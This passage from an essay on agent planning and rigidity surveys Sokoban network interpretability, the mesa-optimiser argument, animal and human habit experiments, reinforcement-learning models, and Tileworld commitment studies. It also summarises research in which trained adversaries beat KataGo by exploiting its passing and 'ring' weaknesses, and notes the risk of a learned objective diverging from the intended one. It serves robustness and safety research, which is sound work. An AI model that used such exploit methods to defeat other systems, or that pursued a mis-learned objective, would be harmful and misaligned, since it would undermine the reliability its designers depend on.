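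Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the mechanism. The network contains what they call path channels, each of which holds a number for every square. A high number in a "right" channel means a box on that square will move right. Small sets of weights extend these paths square by square, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. An obstacle produces negative numbers, which spread back along the path and erase its last few steps so another path can replace them. Where two paths conflict, the stronger suppresses the weaker.

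Erasing what the 59 path channels had stored from earlier steps cut the success rate by 57.6%. Doing the same to the 37 other channels cut it by 10.5%. Doing it to only 37 randomly chosen path channels, to match that number, still cut the rate by 41.3%.

The 2024 study offers some support for the rival explanation that DRC has a collection of heuristics that merely look like planning. Its researchers looked for a place where DRC stores the value of each plan and didn't find one. They also found no relation between DRC's thinking time and how many positions a standard search algorithm examines on the same level. They concluded, with low confidence, that DRC doesn't generate several plans and pick the one with the highest value. When they adapted DRC to larger boards, it solved zigzag corridors on grids up to 15×15 but failed on grids of 16×16 and larger, however long it had to think.

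The 2025 results weaken that explanation. Multiplying the path-extending weights by 1.4 let the network solve a 40×40 level, although it had trained only on 10×10 levels. This suggests that its method was general but the signal faded over long distances.

The two explanations may be less opposed than they sound. "Extend the path by one square" and "erase a path that meets a wall" are both heuristics. Together they produce alternatives, reject the ones that fail and determine the move, which meets Sourbut's definition of deliberation. However, DRC seems to compare pieces of routes by signal strength, not whole plans by their predicted value.

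### When training favours search

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues asked in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) when training would produce a network that searches and when it would produce heuristics. They call a network a mesa-optimiser if it searches internally for outputs that score well on some objective. Their concern is safety, because the network's objective may differ from the one its designers trained it on. For example, an agent trained in mazes where every door was red might learn to look for red things instead of doors.

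Their argument starts from the idea that good performance requires a certain amount of selection, in training or at the time of decision. They measure selection in bits, where one bit halves the set of policies still under consideration. Let P be the selection that training can do and N the number of situations that each need a different policy. Let x be the selection that the network does for itself in each situation, and f(x) the amount of training needed to build a network capable of it. The total for each situation is

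(P − f(x))/N + x

Training must divide its remaining effort among all N situations, while the network can direct its whole search at the one it is in. The best x is where f′(x) = N, the point at which one more bit of search would take N bits of training to build.

Suppose P is 10,000 and f(x) is x². With 2 situations, the best x is 1, and nearly all of the 5,000 bits for each situation come from training. With 200 situations, the best x is 100. All of the training then goes into building the search, which provides 100 bits in each situation. A network with only heuristics would have 50. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model. It assumes, for instance, that nothing learned in one situation helps in another.

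They expect other pressures to matter too. A preference for simple networks favours search, because a method for solving any maze is shorter to describe than every turn in one long maze. Memory favours search by giving the network more time to finish its computations. A penalty on running time favours heuristics, because it rewards doing the work during training. Gradient descent may also have trouble producing search, since it improves a network in small steps and half a search procedure may be useless.

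The Sokoban network fits some of this well. It applies the same small sets of weights to every square, so it can store one way to extend a path and use it anywhere on any level. It also has memory, so it can benefit from seeing the same position several times in a row. Without memory, it would give the same output each time.

The prediction about running time is harder to confirm. DRC learned to walk in circles despite a penalty on every step, presumably because finishing a level earns 10 points and a bad push can lose them. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues also trained versions that could wait in place for a smaller penalty. As the penalty for waiting shrank, the agents waited more and circled less, but their total thinking time stayed about the same. A much heavier penalty might still remove the planning. The training also didn't penalize the computation inside each step, where much of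 the planning happens.

Hubinger and colleagues thought that a network trained to play chess well without a search program would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search. Networks now do play well without one, and at least some of them look ahead, but looking ahead falls short of a tree search. With the number of parameters fixed, Ruoss and colleagues found that puzzle accuracy was 54.7% with 2 layers, 81.3% with 16 and 79.5% with 32. This doesn't settle whether the networks do a tree search, because a network would need several layers either to search from layer to layer or to combine simple heuristics into complicated ones.

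None of these experiments tests the main prediction, that more varied situations favour search. The Sokoban agents in the 2024 study had 900,000 training levels, which fits the prediction but doesn't isolate the effect of variety. A direct test would train separate copies of the same network on ten, a thousand and a million levels, and look for internal plans in each copy.

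## What rigid behaviour is and how saving computation causes it

An agent that follows a designer's rule or a trained network relies on comparisons made under earlier conditions. If conditions change, it may keep doing what used to be best. This counts as rigidity only if the agent could have detected the change and another action would now serve its goals better. Agents also persist in wrong actions for other reasons, so we need a way to distinguish rigidity from those cases.

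### A test for rigidity

A test for rigidity starts with a situation in which the agent's usual action is best. The tester then changes something that makes another action better, without changing the agent's goals, and checks whether the agent's behaviour changes.

Suppose the delivery robot's main road closes and the robot still drives into the closure. It may not have received the notice, or it may be unable to drive any other route. It may also be right to continue, because the side road is icy and would delay it even longer. A tester can rule out these explanations by confirming that the notice is in the robot's memory, ordering the robot to take the side road to see if it arrives, and timing both routes. An agent can also have good reason to keep to a plan without reconsidering it at every step.

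An agent can fail this test on a particular occasion even if its rule saves time overall, as the delivery robot's does.

Psychologists have used a test like this, called outcome devaluation, on animals since the early 1980s. A rat learns to press a lever for food pellets. Away from the lever, the experimenters let it eat the pellets and then make it ill, until it refuses them. Then they give it the lever again, but no pellets come out, so the rat can't learn from the test itself that pressing now leads to something unpleasant. It can only work this out by combining two facts it already knows, that the lever produces pellets and that pellets make it ill.

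In 1982, the psychologist Christopher Adams found that the result depended on how much the rats had practised. After the pellets had made them ill, rats that had earned 100 pellets pressed the lever less, but rats that had earned 500 pressed about as much as rats that had never been ill. The heavily trained rats refused the pellets, so they knew to avoid them, and they needed no skill to stop pressing.

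### Water jars and the digger wasp

Abraham Luchins published a similar experiment on people in 1942. In one of his problems, people had to measure out 100 units of water using jars that hold 21, 127 and 3 units. The solution is to fill the largest jar, pour off 21 once and pour off 3 twice. Luchins gave people several problems with this solution, followed by one with jars of 23, 49 and 3 units and a target of 20. The practised method works here too (49 − 23 − 3 − 3), but filling the first jar and pouring off 3 is quicker. Most of them kept using the long method, while people who hadn't practised it nearly always found the short one.

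This isn't clearly rigid, because the long method gives the right answer and looking for a better one takes effort. Another of Luchins's problems is better evidence. The jars hold 28, 76 and 3 units, and the target is 25. The practised method now gives 42, but 28 − 3 still works. Many of the people who had practised the method failed to solve the problem, though the subtraction is easy and people who hadn't practised had little trouble. Luchins also had some people write "Don't be blind" on their papers before the later problems, and more of them then found the short method. Evidently they could find it but hadn't been looking for it.

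The most famous example of rigidity is a digger wasp of the genus *Sphex*. She brings a paralysed cricket to her burrow, leaves it at the entrance, goes inside to inspect, then comes out and drags it in. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, she brings it back to the entrance and inspects the burrow again. In the usual version of the story, she does this forty times and would go on forever. Dennett and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter popularised the story, and Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for mindless behaviour that looks intelligent.

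In *The Sphex story*, the philosopher Fred Keijzer (2013) traced the story to its sources and found that the evidence was mixed from the start. The French naturalist Henri Fabre reported the forty repetitions in 1879, but he also reported that wasps of the same species in another colony soon dragged the cricket straight in, one of them after two or three trials. George and Elizabeth Peckham later moved an American wasp's prey on three days, and she broke the routine after four, four and seven repetitions. The engineer Dean Wooldridge, whose 1963 version most later writers copied, left out the Peckhams' result, although the biology book he seems to have taken the story from describes it in the same paragraph.

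The most thorough study Keijzer found was published in 1985 by the biologist Jane Brockmann, who tested 31 wasps and moved each wasp's prey up to fifteen times. Twelve wasps repeated the inspection every time, ten broke out of the routine, five gave up searching for the prey, and four did not finish for other reasons.

Even the twelve may not have been rigid. Brockmann thought that repositioning the prey and re-entering the nest was almost certainly useful, because prey can get stuck if the wasp pulls it in backwards. Walter Teschner observed that some digger wasps go inside to turn around, and suggested that parasites might be another reason to inspect again. The experiment can't show rigidity unless skipping the inspection would have been better for the wasp, and that isn't clear.

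### Stored values

One way to save computation is to store a number for how good each action has been and choose the action with the highest number. Reinforcement-learning researchers call this model-free learning, because the agent doesn't use a model of what its actions lead to. A common way to update the stored value V after receiving a reward r is

V ← V + α(r − V)

where α, the learning rate, sets how far each new reward moves the value.

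Suppose a lever has a stored value of 10, another action is worth 4, and α is 0.1. If the lever stops giving reward, each press reduces its stored value by a tenth, to 9, 8.1, 7.29 and so on. The value is 4.30 after eight presses and 3.87 after nine, so the agent switches after the ninth. Those nine presses earn nothing, while the other action would have earned 36. A planner that knows the lever leads to food and that the food is now worthless would switch at once.

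A learning rate of 0.5 would reduce the delay to two presses, but it would also make the agent overreact to chance. If the lever's normal payoff varied with a standard deviation of 4, the stored value would typically be off by about 0.9 with the lower learning rate and 2.3 with the higher one. An agent learning from noisy rewards can't easily tell an unlucky press from a permanent change.

An agent that does worse than before gets evidence that something is wrong. But if the lever still yields 10 and the other action improves from 4 to 20, the agent gets no such evidence, and it will press the lever forever unless it occasionally tries the other action or learns of the improvement some other way.

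A stored value can also become outdated when an action pays off only after several steps. Suppose a robot can enter a building through door A or door B. Door A leads to hall 1 and then room 1, where the robot earns 10. Door B leads to hall 2 and then room 2, where it earns 1. The two rooms then swap rewards, and the robot finds this out on trips that start in the halls. Door B is now better, but the robot hasn't used either door since the swap, so their stored values haven't changed and it still picks A.

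### Successor representations

An agent can avoid this mistake without planning by storing where each choice leads separately from what each place is worth. The neuroscientist Peter Dayan proposed this method, the successor representation, in 1993. In a simplified form of the equation in *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*, the value of a state s is

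V(s) = Σ M(s, s′) R(s′)

Here R(s′) is the reward in state s′, and M(s, s′) is how often the agent expects to visit s′ after starting in s, with later visits counting for less. The sum is over all states s′.

Door A leads the robot to one visit to room 1 and none to room 2, so its value, ignoring the discount for later visits, is 1 × 10 + 0 × 1 = 10. After the rooms swap rewards, the same calculation gives 1 × 1 + 0 × 10 = 1 for door A and 10 for door B, so the robot immediately switches to door B. *Reward Bases* explains that an agent that stores M can easily recompute its values after any change in the rewards.

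Now suppose the rewards stay where they were but the routes change, so that hall 1 leads to room 2 and hall 2 leads to room 1. The robot again learns this on trips that start in the halls. It updates its predictions for the halls, but its stored prediction for door A is still one visit to room 1, so it calculates a value of 10 for door A and makes the wrong choice.

| Type of agent | Choice after the rewards swap | Choice after the routes swap |
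|---|---|---|
| Stored values | A (wrong) | A (wrong) |
| Successor representation | B (right) | A (wrong) |
| Planner | B (right) | B (right) |

In 2017, Ida Momennejad and colleagues tested how people respond to changes in rewards and changes in sequences. *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* reports that people first learned two sequences of three pictures, each ending in a different reward. They then saw only the later part of each sequence, with either the rewards or the last pictures swapped, and finally chose between the two starting pictures. People changed their preference more often when the rewards had changed than when the sequences had. A successor representation predicts this pattern, and *Rigid reduced successor representation as a potential mechanism for addiction* quotes the researchers as calling it a "subtler, more cognitive notion of habit".

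People sometimes adapted to the changed sequences. A successor representation alone would not allow this, so they probably combine it with some planning. A planner that learns routes more slowly than rewards might also produce the pattern. *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts* includes simulations of such a planner, with learning rates of 0.9 for rewards and 0.3 for routes.

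### When habit should give way to planning

Neither stored values nor planning alone can explain why Adams's rats changed with practice. An agent that used only stored values would ignore the devaluation after 100 pellets as well as after 500, and a pure planner would respond to it in both cases. The rats seem to have had both methods and to have moved from planning to stored values.

The neuroscientists Nathaniel Daw, Yael Niv and Peter Dayan proposed an explanation in 2005. In their model, a planner and a store of values each estimate what an action is worth and how uncertain that estimate is, and the system with the less uncertain estimate controls the choice. The planner does better early in training because it makes good use of a few experiences. With practice the stored values become reliable, while the planner still makes errors because it can't search every possible future, so control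 passes to habit. The model also explains why rats stay sensitive to devaluation for longer when an action is close to the food, since the planner has fewer steps to search.

In this model the agent relies on habit when habit is more accurate. This doesn't save any thinking, because the agent needs estimates from both systems to compare them. In 2011 Mehdi Keramati and colleagues made time the main factor, assuming that planning gives accurate values but is slow. The agent estimates how much better its choice would be if it knew the true values, and plans only if this gain is larger than the reward it would miss while thinking. This is the stopping rule from the theory of the value of computation, applied to a choice between habit and planning.

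Suppose again that the lever's stored value is 10 and the alternative is worth 4. Early in training, the agent considers it equally likely that the lever is really worth 18 or 2. Planning would reveal which. If the lever is worth 2, the agent would switch and gain 2, so planning gains it 1 on average. If planning takes one second and the agent normally earns 0.5 a second, it should plan. After long practice, the agent considers the lever worth either 11 or 9. Both are more than 4, so planning can no longer change its choice, and it acts from habit.

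If the food then becomes worthless, planning would improve the result by 4 and incur a penalty of 0.5 for the computation. But the agent's estimate of its uncertainty is out of date, so it doesn't plan, and at least its first press is rigid.

### Policy compression

An agent can also save resources by distinguishing fewer situations. Suppose action L gives a reward of 1 in 90% of situations, action R gives a reward of 1 in the other 10%, and the wrong action gives nothing. An agent that always chooses correctly averages 1 per decision, while one that always chooses L averages 0.9 and doesn't need to look at the situation.

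Researchers measure what the second agent saves with mutual information, which is how much its actions depend on the situation. Lai and Gershman (2024), in *Human decision making balances reward maximization and policy compression*, call this quantity policy complexity:

I = Σ P(s) Σ π(a|s) log₂[π(a|s)/P(a)]

The first sum is over situations s and the second over actions a. P(s) is how often situation s occurs, π(a|s) is the probability of choosing action a in it, and P(a) is how often the agent chooses a overall. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit. An agent that does the same thing everywhere has π(a|s) = P(a), so every logarithm is zero. The agent that always chooses correctly uses

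0.9 log₂(1/0.9) + 0.1 log₂(1/0.1) = 0.47 bits

per decision. Always choosing L therefore saves 0.47 bits and loses 0.1 of reward. The whole loss is in the rare situations, where the agent is wrong every time.

Now let each bit have a price k, and let Q(s, a) be the reward for action a in situation s. The agent should maximise its average reward minus kI. To find the best policy, take one situation and consider shifting a little probability towards action a. Relative to the size of the shift, this adds Q(s, a) to the reward and k log₂[π(a|s)/P(a)] to the cost. (A constant also appears in the cost, but it is the same for every action.) If the policy is already the best one, moving probability from one action to another can't help, so the difference

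Q(s, a) − k log₂[π(a|s)/P(a)]

must be equal for all the actions the agent uses in that situation. Solving for π gives

π(a|s) ∝ P(a) × 2^(Q(s, a)/k)

where ∝ means that we scale the results so that the probabilities add up to 1. Lai and Gershman give the same policy with a different base for the exponent. Since P(a) itself depends on the policy, they use an algorithm that starts from a guess, calculates the policy, recalculates P(a), and repeats until the numbers settle.

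The factor P(a) makes the agent more likely to choose actions it often takes elsewhere, even if they are wrong in the present situation. When the penalty per bit is small, the reward outweighs this effect. The table shows what happens in the example as the penalty increases.

| Price per bit | Correct in common situations | Correct in rare situations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | over 99.9% | 99% |
| 0.2 | 99.8% | 72% |
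| 0.25 | 99.7% | 44% |
| 0.3 | 99.9% | 11% |
| 0.32 or more | 100% | 0% |

Behaviour in the common situations hardly changes, so an evaluation that mostly samples those situations would not reveal a problem. An overall score would fall from 100% to no lower than 90%.

If the rare payoff is 100 instead of 1, an agent that is always right earns 0.9 + 10 = 10.9 per decision. An agent that always chooses L still earns 0.9, so it now loses 10 per decision to save the same 0.47 bits. If the agent can have only one fixed action, R is better even though it is wrong 90% of the time, because always choosing R earns 10 per decision and loses only 0.9.

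An agent that correctly minimises its use of information therefore takes the stakes into account. The danger arises when somebody sets the policy while the rare payoff is 1 and it later rises to 100. The same danger arises when a designer picks the default action by counting how often each action is right.

Lai and Gershman tested the theory on 200 people, who learned which of three keys to press for each of three pictures. When one picture appeared three times as often as each of the others, people who made a mistake on a less common picture were more likely to press the common picture's key than the other wrong key, though the effect was small. The effect was larger when two keys always earned a reward for the same picture and one of them also earned a reward for all the other pictures. People then preferred the shared key. When people had one second to respond instead of two, their choices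 depended less on the picture, and they pressed the most common key by mistake more often. *Action subsampling supports policy compression in large action spaces* similarly predicts that when a task has a safe default action, people will use it more as deadlines get shorter.

Policy complexity, which is measured in bits, is an imperfect measure of how much an artificial agent deliberates. Lai and Gershman distinguish it from computational complexity, the number of operations needed to run an algorithm. A choice between two chess moves takes at most one bit to specify, but working out which move is better could require searching millions of positions. Reducing policy complexity by 0.47 bits could therefore save an artificial agent almost no computation or a great deal, depending on how hard it is to recognise the rare situation.

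*Control when confidence is costly* (Olivos Castillo, Schrater and Pitkow, 2024) studies an agent that must keep an object near a target using noisy observations and is penalised for the information it extracts from them. The object can drift in three directions: one in which errors grow quickly, one that is nearly stable, and one that is completely stable. The observations are equally good in all three. The best strategy is to estimate the object's position carefully in the direction where errors grow quickly and ignore the observations from the completely stable one.

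This is sensible as long as the stable direction stays stable. If it became volatile, the agent would have no estimate of the growing error, even though its sensors still detected it. Olivos Castillo and colleagues leave environments that change over time to later work, but suggest that an agent could track such changes if it used extra resources to represent them.

### Shortcuts without a check

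Every shortcut depends on some assumption, and the main-road rule depends on the road being open. Checking whether it is open takes time and nearly always gives the same result, so the check is an obvious thing to remove when somebody wants the agent to run faster.

Suppose a program pays invoices and checks the currency on each one, using resources worth 1 per check. One invoice in 1,000 is in a foreign currency, and paying it wrongly loses 500. The check prevents an average loss of 0.5 per invoice, so the program does better if it stops checking. After it stops, a new supplier's invoices raise the share in a foreign currency to 1 in 10. The check would now prevent an average loss of 50 per invoice. The program could detect the change from the currency printed on every invoice, but it no longer reads that part.

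When the designer removed the check, the program lost its protection against individual errors and its only way of detecting that errors had become more common. An agent that uses stored values is affected by its bad choices and slowly corrects them, but here the losses may appear in somebody else's accounts. The program could instead check one invoice in ten at random, which uses resources worth 0.1 per invoice. It would then find its first foreign invoice about 100 invoices after the change, on average, and could go back to checking every invoice.

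A trained network can lack a check for unfamiliar situations even though nobody removed one. Training adjusts its outputs for situations in the training data, but the network also produces outputs for situations unlike those. The usual training procedure doesn't make it signal when it is outside the range where its judgements are reliable.

### Weaknesses of superhuman Go programs

The strongest Go programs combine a trained network with a great deal of search. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) looked for weaknesses in KataGo, the strongest publicly available program. They trained an opponent, called an adversary, to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. This took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo.

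The first adversary the researchers trained beat KataGo's network without search in 99.9% of games by getting it to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. The researchers then added a simple rule that KataGo can't pass until passing no longer affects the result, and this adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games. A new adversary exploits another weakness by getting KataGo to form a large ring of connected stones, which KataGo treats as safe until it is too late to prevent their capture. This adversary plays badly in general and loses to human amateurs. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the method from the game records and used it to beat a top-ranked KataGo program in more than 90% of games.

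More search helped KataGo, but not much. When it searched 4,096 positions per move, which is enough to make it much stronger than the best human players, it lost 97% of games. It lost 82% of 50 games at 1 million positions per move and 72% of 50 games at 10 million. Almost 2,500 times as much search therefore prevented about a quarter of the losses. Searching 10 million positions takes more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

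Retraining worked very well against the original adversary but not against new ones. From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its practice games from positions that contained the trap. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against KataGo, even when KataGo searched only 32 positions per move. After Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, it won 47% of games against KataGo searching 4,096 positions per move, and 17.5% of 40 games against KataGo searching 100,000.

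In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tried stronger defences and trained new adversaries against each. The table shows how often the defended programs lost.

| Defence | Positions searched per move | Games lost |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo's own retraining, up to May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training against new adversaries | 65,536 | 42% |
| A different type of network (a vision transformer) | 65,536 | 78% |

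Nearly all of the successful adversaries used some version of the ring. Human players find these versions similar and about equally easy to defend against, but programs that learned to handle one remained vulnerable to the next. The exception was an adversary that got KataGo to give away two stones for no reason. It beat the December 2023 version in 91% of games when KataGo searched 512 positions per move, but was less effective when KataGo searched more.

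The effect of extra search also depended on the adversary, so an increase that stops one attack almost completely may do little against another. Tseng and colleagues trained one adversary against the program that had been through nine rounds of defence. It won 81% of games when the program searched 512 positions per move, but only 4% when the program searched 4,096. The 42% in the table is the win rate of a different adversary, against which the program searched 16 times as many positions again.

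Changing the type of network didn't remove the weakness, so Tseng and colleagues suspect the training method. A program that learns by playing against copies of itself meets only opponents with the same habits, and it may never see the positions it misjudges. The researchers suggest training against a wider range of attacks, which would require faster ways to find them. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes one such method, MADRID, which doesn't need to train an opponent to look for situations that an agent handles badly.

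These losses are partly rigidity and partly incompetence. Missing information doesn't explain them, because the whole board is visible and the goal never changes. In the games that more search would have saved, KataGo could have detected the danger but acted on a judgement that no longer fitted the position. It seems unable to evaluate the ring correctly in the games it loses even when searching 10 million positions per move. Its search relies on the network to evaluate the positions it reaches, so it can repeat the network's mistake many times.

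KataGo's estimates give little warning of either problem. Wang and colleagues found that in the games it lost, KataGo typically put its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. A stopping rule based on these estimates would reduce computation in exactly the positions where KataGo needed more. A check on whether to think further is useful only if it relies on something other than the judgement it is checking. The rule against early passing met this condition because it depended only on the state of the board, but it protected KataGo from only one mistake, which the researchers already knew about.

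## When to keep a plan and when to reconsider it

An agent with a plan needs some way to notice when the plan no longer fits the situation. The plan saves no thinking if the agent compares all its options again at every step, but an agent that never compares them again will be rigid when conditions change. Most designs combine commitment with a reconsideration trigger. Commitment means keeping the chosen plan without reopening the choice at every step, and the trigger is a test that takes little computation and determines when to reopen it.

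### Why a limited agent makes plans

In *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, the philosopher Michael Bratman gives two reasons for an agent to make some decisions before it has to act. The first is that deliberation takes time, and an agent often has little time when it has to act, so it can do better by thinking beforehand and letting the result guide what it does later. The second is that agents need to coordinate with one another and with their own later actions. If Bratman plans to fly home to San Francisco on Sunday, his spouse can plan to meet him when he arrives.

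A plan also reduces the thinking that is left to do. Bratman's plan leaves open how he will get to the airport, which gives him a definite question to answer, and it also narrows his options. He ignores the afternoon limousine because it clashes with his plan to meet an old friend, and compares only a cab and a bus.

These benefits depend on the plan staying in place. If Bratman kept asking whether to fly on Sunday, he would also have to keep rethinking the cab, the friend and the meeting at the other end. But he made the plan without knowing everything that would happen before Sunday, so he must sometimes be willing to drop it.

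### Filtering out conflicting options

In *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (1988), Bratman, Israel and Pollack turned this account into a design for an artificial agent. One part of the agent generates ways of carrying out its plan, and another generates new options when the surroundings change. A filter then checks every option against the plan. The agent deliberates about the options that are compatible with the plan and normally drops the rest without weighing them.

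The exception is the filter override, a list of conditions under which an option that conflicts with the plan passes the filter anyway. When an option meets one of these conditions, the agent weighs it against the part of the plan it conflicts with, and may still decide to keep the plan.

Bratman and colleagues illustrate the possible outcomes with Rosie, a robot that repairs computer equipment. Rosie goes to fix a faulty screen and brings a new picture tube, planning to replace the old one.

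| What Rosie finds | What she does | Was it worth reconsidering? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone has turned the contrast down | Reconsiders and turns it up | Yes, by a wide margin |
| She could repair the old tube, which is slightly better than replacing it | Reconsiders and repairs it | No, the comparison took too long |
| She could repair the old tube, but it would soon fail again | Reconsiders and replaces it anyway | No, the plan didn't change |
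| There is a spare tube of another kind, worse than hers | Uses her own without reconsidering | No |
| The spare is slightly better, and comparing the two is easy | Uses her own without reconsidering | Yes |
| The spare is slightly better, but comparing them would keep her from important work | Uses her own without reconsidering | No |

In the last case, Rosie installs the worse of two tubes although she knows about the better one. She is rigid on that occasion, like the delivery robot on the day its road was closed. Bratman and colleagues say a well-designed agent can't be faulted for this, because deliberating and then switching tubes would have been worse overall than carrying on.

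### Why a trigger must make mistakes

An ideal trigger would make Rosie reconsider only when doing so would change her plan and the improvement would be worth the effort. To guarantee this, the trigger would have to compute what she would decide, which is the deliberation it is supposed to save. Bratman and colleagues add that if a perfect trigger existed, the designer could have the agent adopt the new option whenever the trigger fired, and deliberation would have no purpose.

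A useful trigger therefore has to take less computation than deliberating, and it can only estimate whether deliberating would be worthwhile. It can make the agent reconsider for nothing, or cause the agent to miss a change worth making. Suppose tubes are expensive, so Rosie reconsiders whenever she finds an alternative to replacing one. This will often save a tube, but it will waste her time when the old tube is about to fail. With a narrower condition, she would waste less time but miss more savings. Bratman and colleagues suggest that an agent might eventually adjust its own trigger, making it less sensitive after too much fruitless deliberation and more sensitive after too many missed opportunities.

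In his later paper, Bratman says that an agent that comes to believe its plan is impossible has to reconsider it, while an agent that merely learns of another advantage of the plan has no reason to. The difficult cases are in between. Suppose you have decided to go to the theatre, and you arrive to find that the tickets cost more than you expected, or that a string quartet is playing nearby. You can still carry out your plan, but it now looks less attractive. Bratman thinks people handle most such cases by habit, since stopping each time to deliberate about whether to deliberate would leave them stuck in deliberation.

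### The Tileworld experiments

Researchers built a simulated world called Tileworld to find out how much commitment is useful. An agent moves around a grid, scoring points by filling holes with tiles. Holes appear and disappear while it works, at a rate the experimenter controls.

In 1991, David Kinny and Michael Georgeff ran experiments in a simplified version of the Tileworld simulation, in which the agent only has to reach a hole. They varied how fast the world changed, how long planning took, and how many steps the agent took before planning again. A "bold" agent finished each plan before making another, while a "cautious" agent replanned at every step. The bold agents did best when planning took a long time, but the cautious agents caught up when planning was quick and the world changed fast.

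A simple calculation shows why planning time matters. Suppose a hole is ten steps away, each step takes one unit of time, and making a plan takes four. The bold agent plans once and arrives after 14 units. The cautious agent plans before every step and arrives after 50. If holes typically last 40 units, the cautious agent will usually arrive too late. If planning takes no time, both agents arrive after ten units, and the cautious one can also change course on the way.

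The bold agent kept walking towards holes that had already disappeared, so Kinny and Georgeff also tested agents that replanned when their target vanished. With this addition, the bold agent performed best at every rate of change.

Pollack, in *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*, repeated the comparison in a richer version of Tileworld, where the agent also had to refuel, build stockpiles, and match the shapes of tiles and holes for extra points. She tested 14 levels of commitment at 11 rates of change, with 51 trials for each combination. At the highest level of commitment, the agent seldom reconsidered before finishing its current plan, while at the lowest it interrupted itself to consider every change it noticed.

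The most committed agent scored higher on average than the least committed one at all 11 rates of change. Its advantage grew as the world sped up, then shrank. The differences weren't enormous, but at nine of the rates they were too large to attribute to chance. The exceptions were the slowest world, where scores varied a great deal from trial to trial, and the fastest, where both agents failed at nearly everything.

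Pollack attributes the rise and fall to two opposing effects. In a slow world, few new options appear and the agent has time to consider them, so filtering them out saves little. As the world speeds up, the agent has more options to consider and less time for each. But it also completes a smaller share of its possible tasks, so each good opportunity it filters out matters more.

Committed agents do best in slowly changing worlds and cautious agents in fast-changing ones, but only if the agents plan quickly and keep heading for a target after it has vanished. People often leave out these conditions when they summarise this research, as Cariani does in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents* when describing Kinny and Georgeff's results. In *Principles of Intention Reconsideration*, Schut and Wooldridge compared a cautious agent with a committed, or "bold", one that never replanned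 on the way to its target, a hole, even if the hole vanished. When planning took no time, the cautious agent overtook the bold one at a rate of change of about 28, on a scale from 1 to 80. When planning took four time steps, the delay hurt the cautious agent most, because it had to plan again after every move.

A fast-changing world is not in itself a reason for an agent to reconsider everything more often. In Kinny and Georgeff's experiments, the committed agent needed only to check whether its target was still there, which took little computation.

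### Choosing a trigger

An agent can easily check for a change that makes its plan pointless, but a trigger for better opportunities is harder to design because the agent can't tell how good an opportunity is without thinking about it.

The simplest approach is to reconsider after a fixed number of steps, as Kinny and Georgeff's agents did. Cariani objects that the decision to reconsider should depend on what has changed, and that the passage of time alone is no reason. An agent that replans every ten steps will sometimes replan when nothing has changed, and sometimes take nine steps before it responds to an important change.

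Pollack and Marc Ringuette, who created Tileworld, had their agent compare scores. It reconsidered when

points for the new hole − points for the current hole > v

A high v makes the agent stick to its plan, and a sufficiently negative v makes it consider everything. Cariani points out that even a small change in the task can defeat this rule. To put numbers on one of his examples, suppose the agent has 95 points and wants to reach 100 as soon as possible. It is heading for a 10-point hole 12 steps away when a 5-point hole appears two steps away. The new hole would get it to 100 much sooner, but under this rule the agent ignores it because it is worth fewer points.

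The agent could instead compare how desirable the two options are overall, given its goals and the distances. Cariani objects that deliberation consists of this same comparison, so the trigger would take about as much computation as the thinking it is meant to save.

Schut and Wooldridge treat the decision as metareasoning, estimating the value of computation for a single computation, namely deliberating about the plan. Their Tileworld agent keeps going as long as

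D < A/N

Here D is the agent's distance to its target, A is its average distance to a square on the grid, and N is the number of holes it expects to have appeared since it last deliberated. The more new holes there are, the closer the nearest one is likely to be.

Suppose the target is 16 steps away, A stays at about 10, and a new hole appears every four steps on average. After three steps, the agent has 13 steps to go and expects 0.75 new holes to have appeared. A/N is 13.3, which is more than the 13 steps left, so it continues. After four steps, it has 12 to go and expects one new hole to have appeared. A/N is now 10, which is less than 12, so it reconsiders.

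The researchers give the agent the average rate at which holes appear in advance, and it calculates N from that rate instead of counting the holes that have appeared. The trigger is therefore a kind of timer whose interval depends on the distance to the target and the speed of the world. If that speed changed, the timer would be wrong until somebody corrected it.

The adaptive agent did well in the tests, where the world changed at a fixed rate within each run. When planning took no time, it did better than both the bold and the cautious agents at every rate of change. When planning took longer, it scored about the same as the bold agent while making far fewer moves, which is an advantage if moving uses fuel. Slower planning also made the adaptive agent reconsider sooner, which Schut and Wooldridge explain by noting that more happens in the world while the agent is planning. But slower planning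 also means that each reconsideration takes longer, which is a reason to reconsider less often. Their general model subtracts a penalty for deliberating, but the Tileworld rule does not.

Cariani also objects that the rule ignores many relevant things, such as how many points the holes are worth. He thinks calling this metareasoning adds little to our understanding of it, since the agent only compares two rough quantities, which he sees as a basic test on its environment.

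His own proposal is to make such tests explicit. Whatever makes an option desirable, such as a hole's points or its distance, he calls a determinant. The agent should reconsider when a conflicting option is much better than the current one on at least one determinant that it can assess at almost no cost:

dᵢ(new) − dᵢ(current) > τᵢ for some i

Here dᵢ is how good an option is on determinant i, and τᵢ is the threshold for that determinant. Suppose the thresholds are 5 points and 5 steps, and the agent is heading for a 10-point hole 10 steps away. A 16-point hole 12 steps away would make it reconsider, and so would a 7-point hole 3 steps away. The agent compares a new option only with its current answer to the same question, such as which hole to fill, so it does not reconsider most of its plan.

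Checking each determinant separately can lead the agent to miss good opportunities and to reconsider needlessly. A 14-point hole six steps away offers more than twice as many points per step as the current target, but it is only 4 points more valuable and four steps closer, and neither difference is large enough to set off the trigger. A 30-point hole on the far side of the grid does set it off, even if the hole will be gone long before the agent could get there. False alarms also become more frequent as the designer adds determinants. If each of ten determinants independently raises a false alarm in 5% of cases, the trigger will raise at least one in about 40% of cases.

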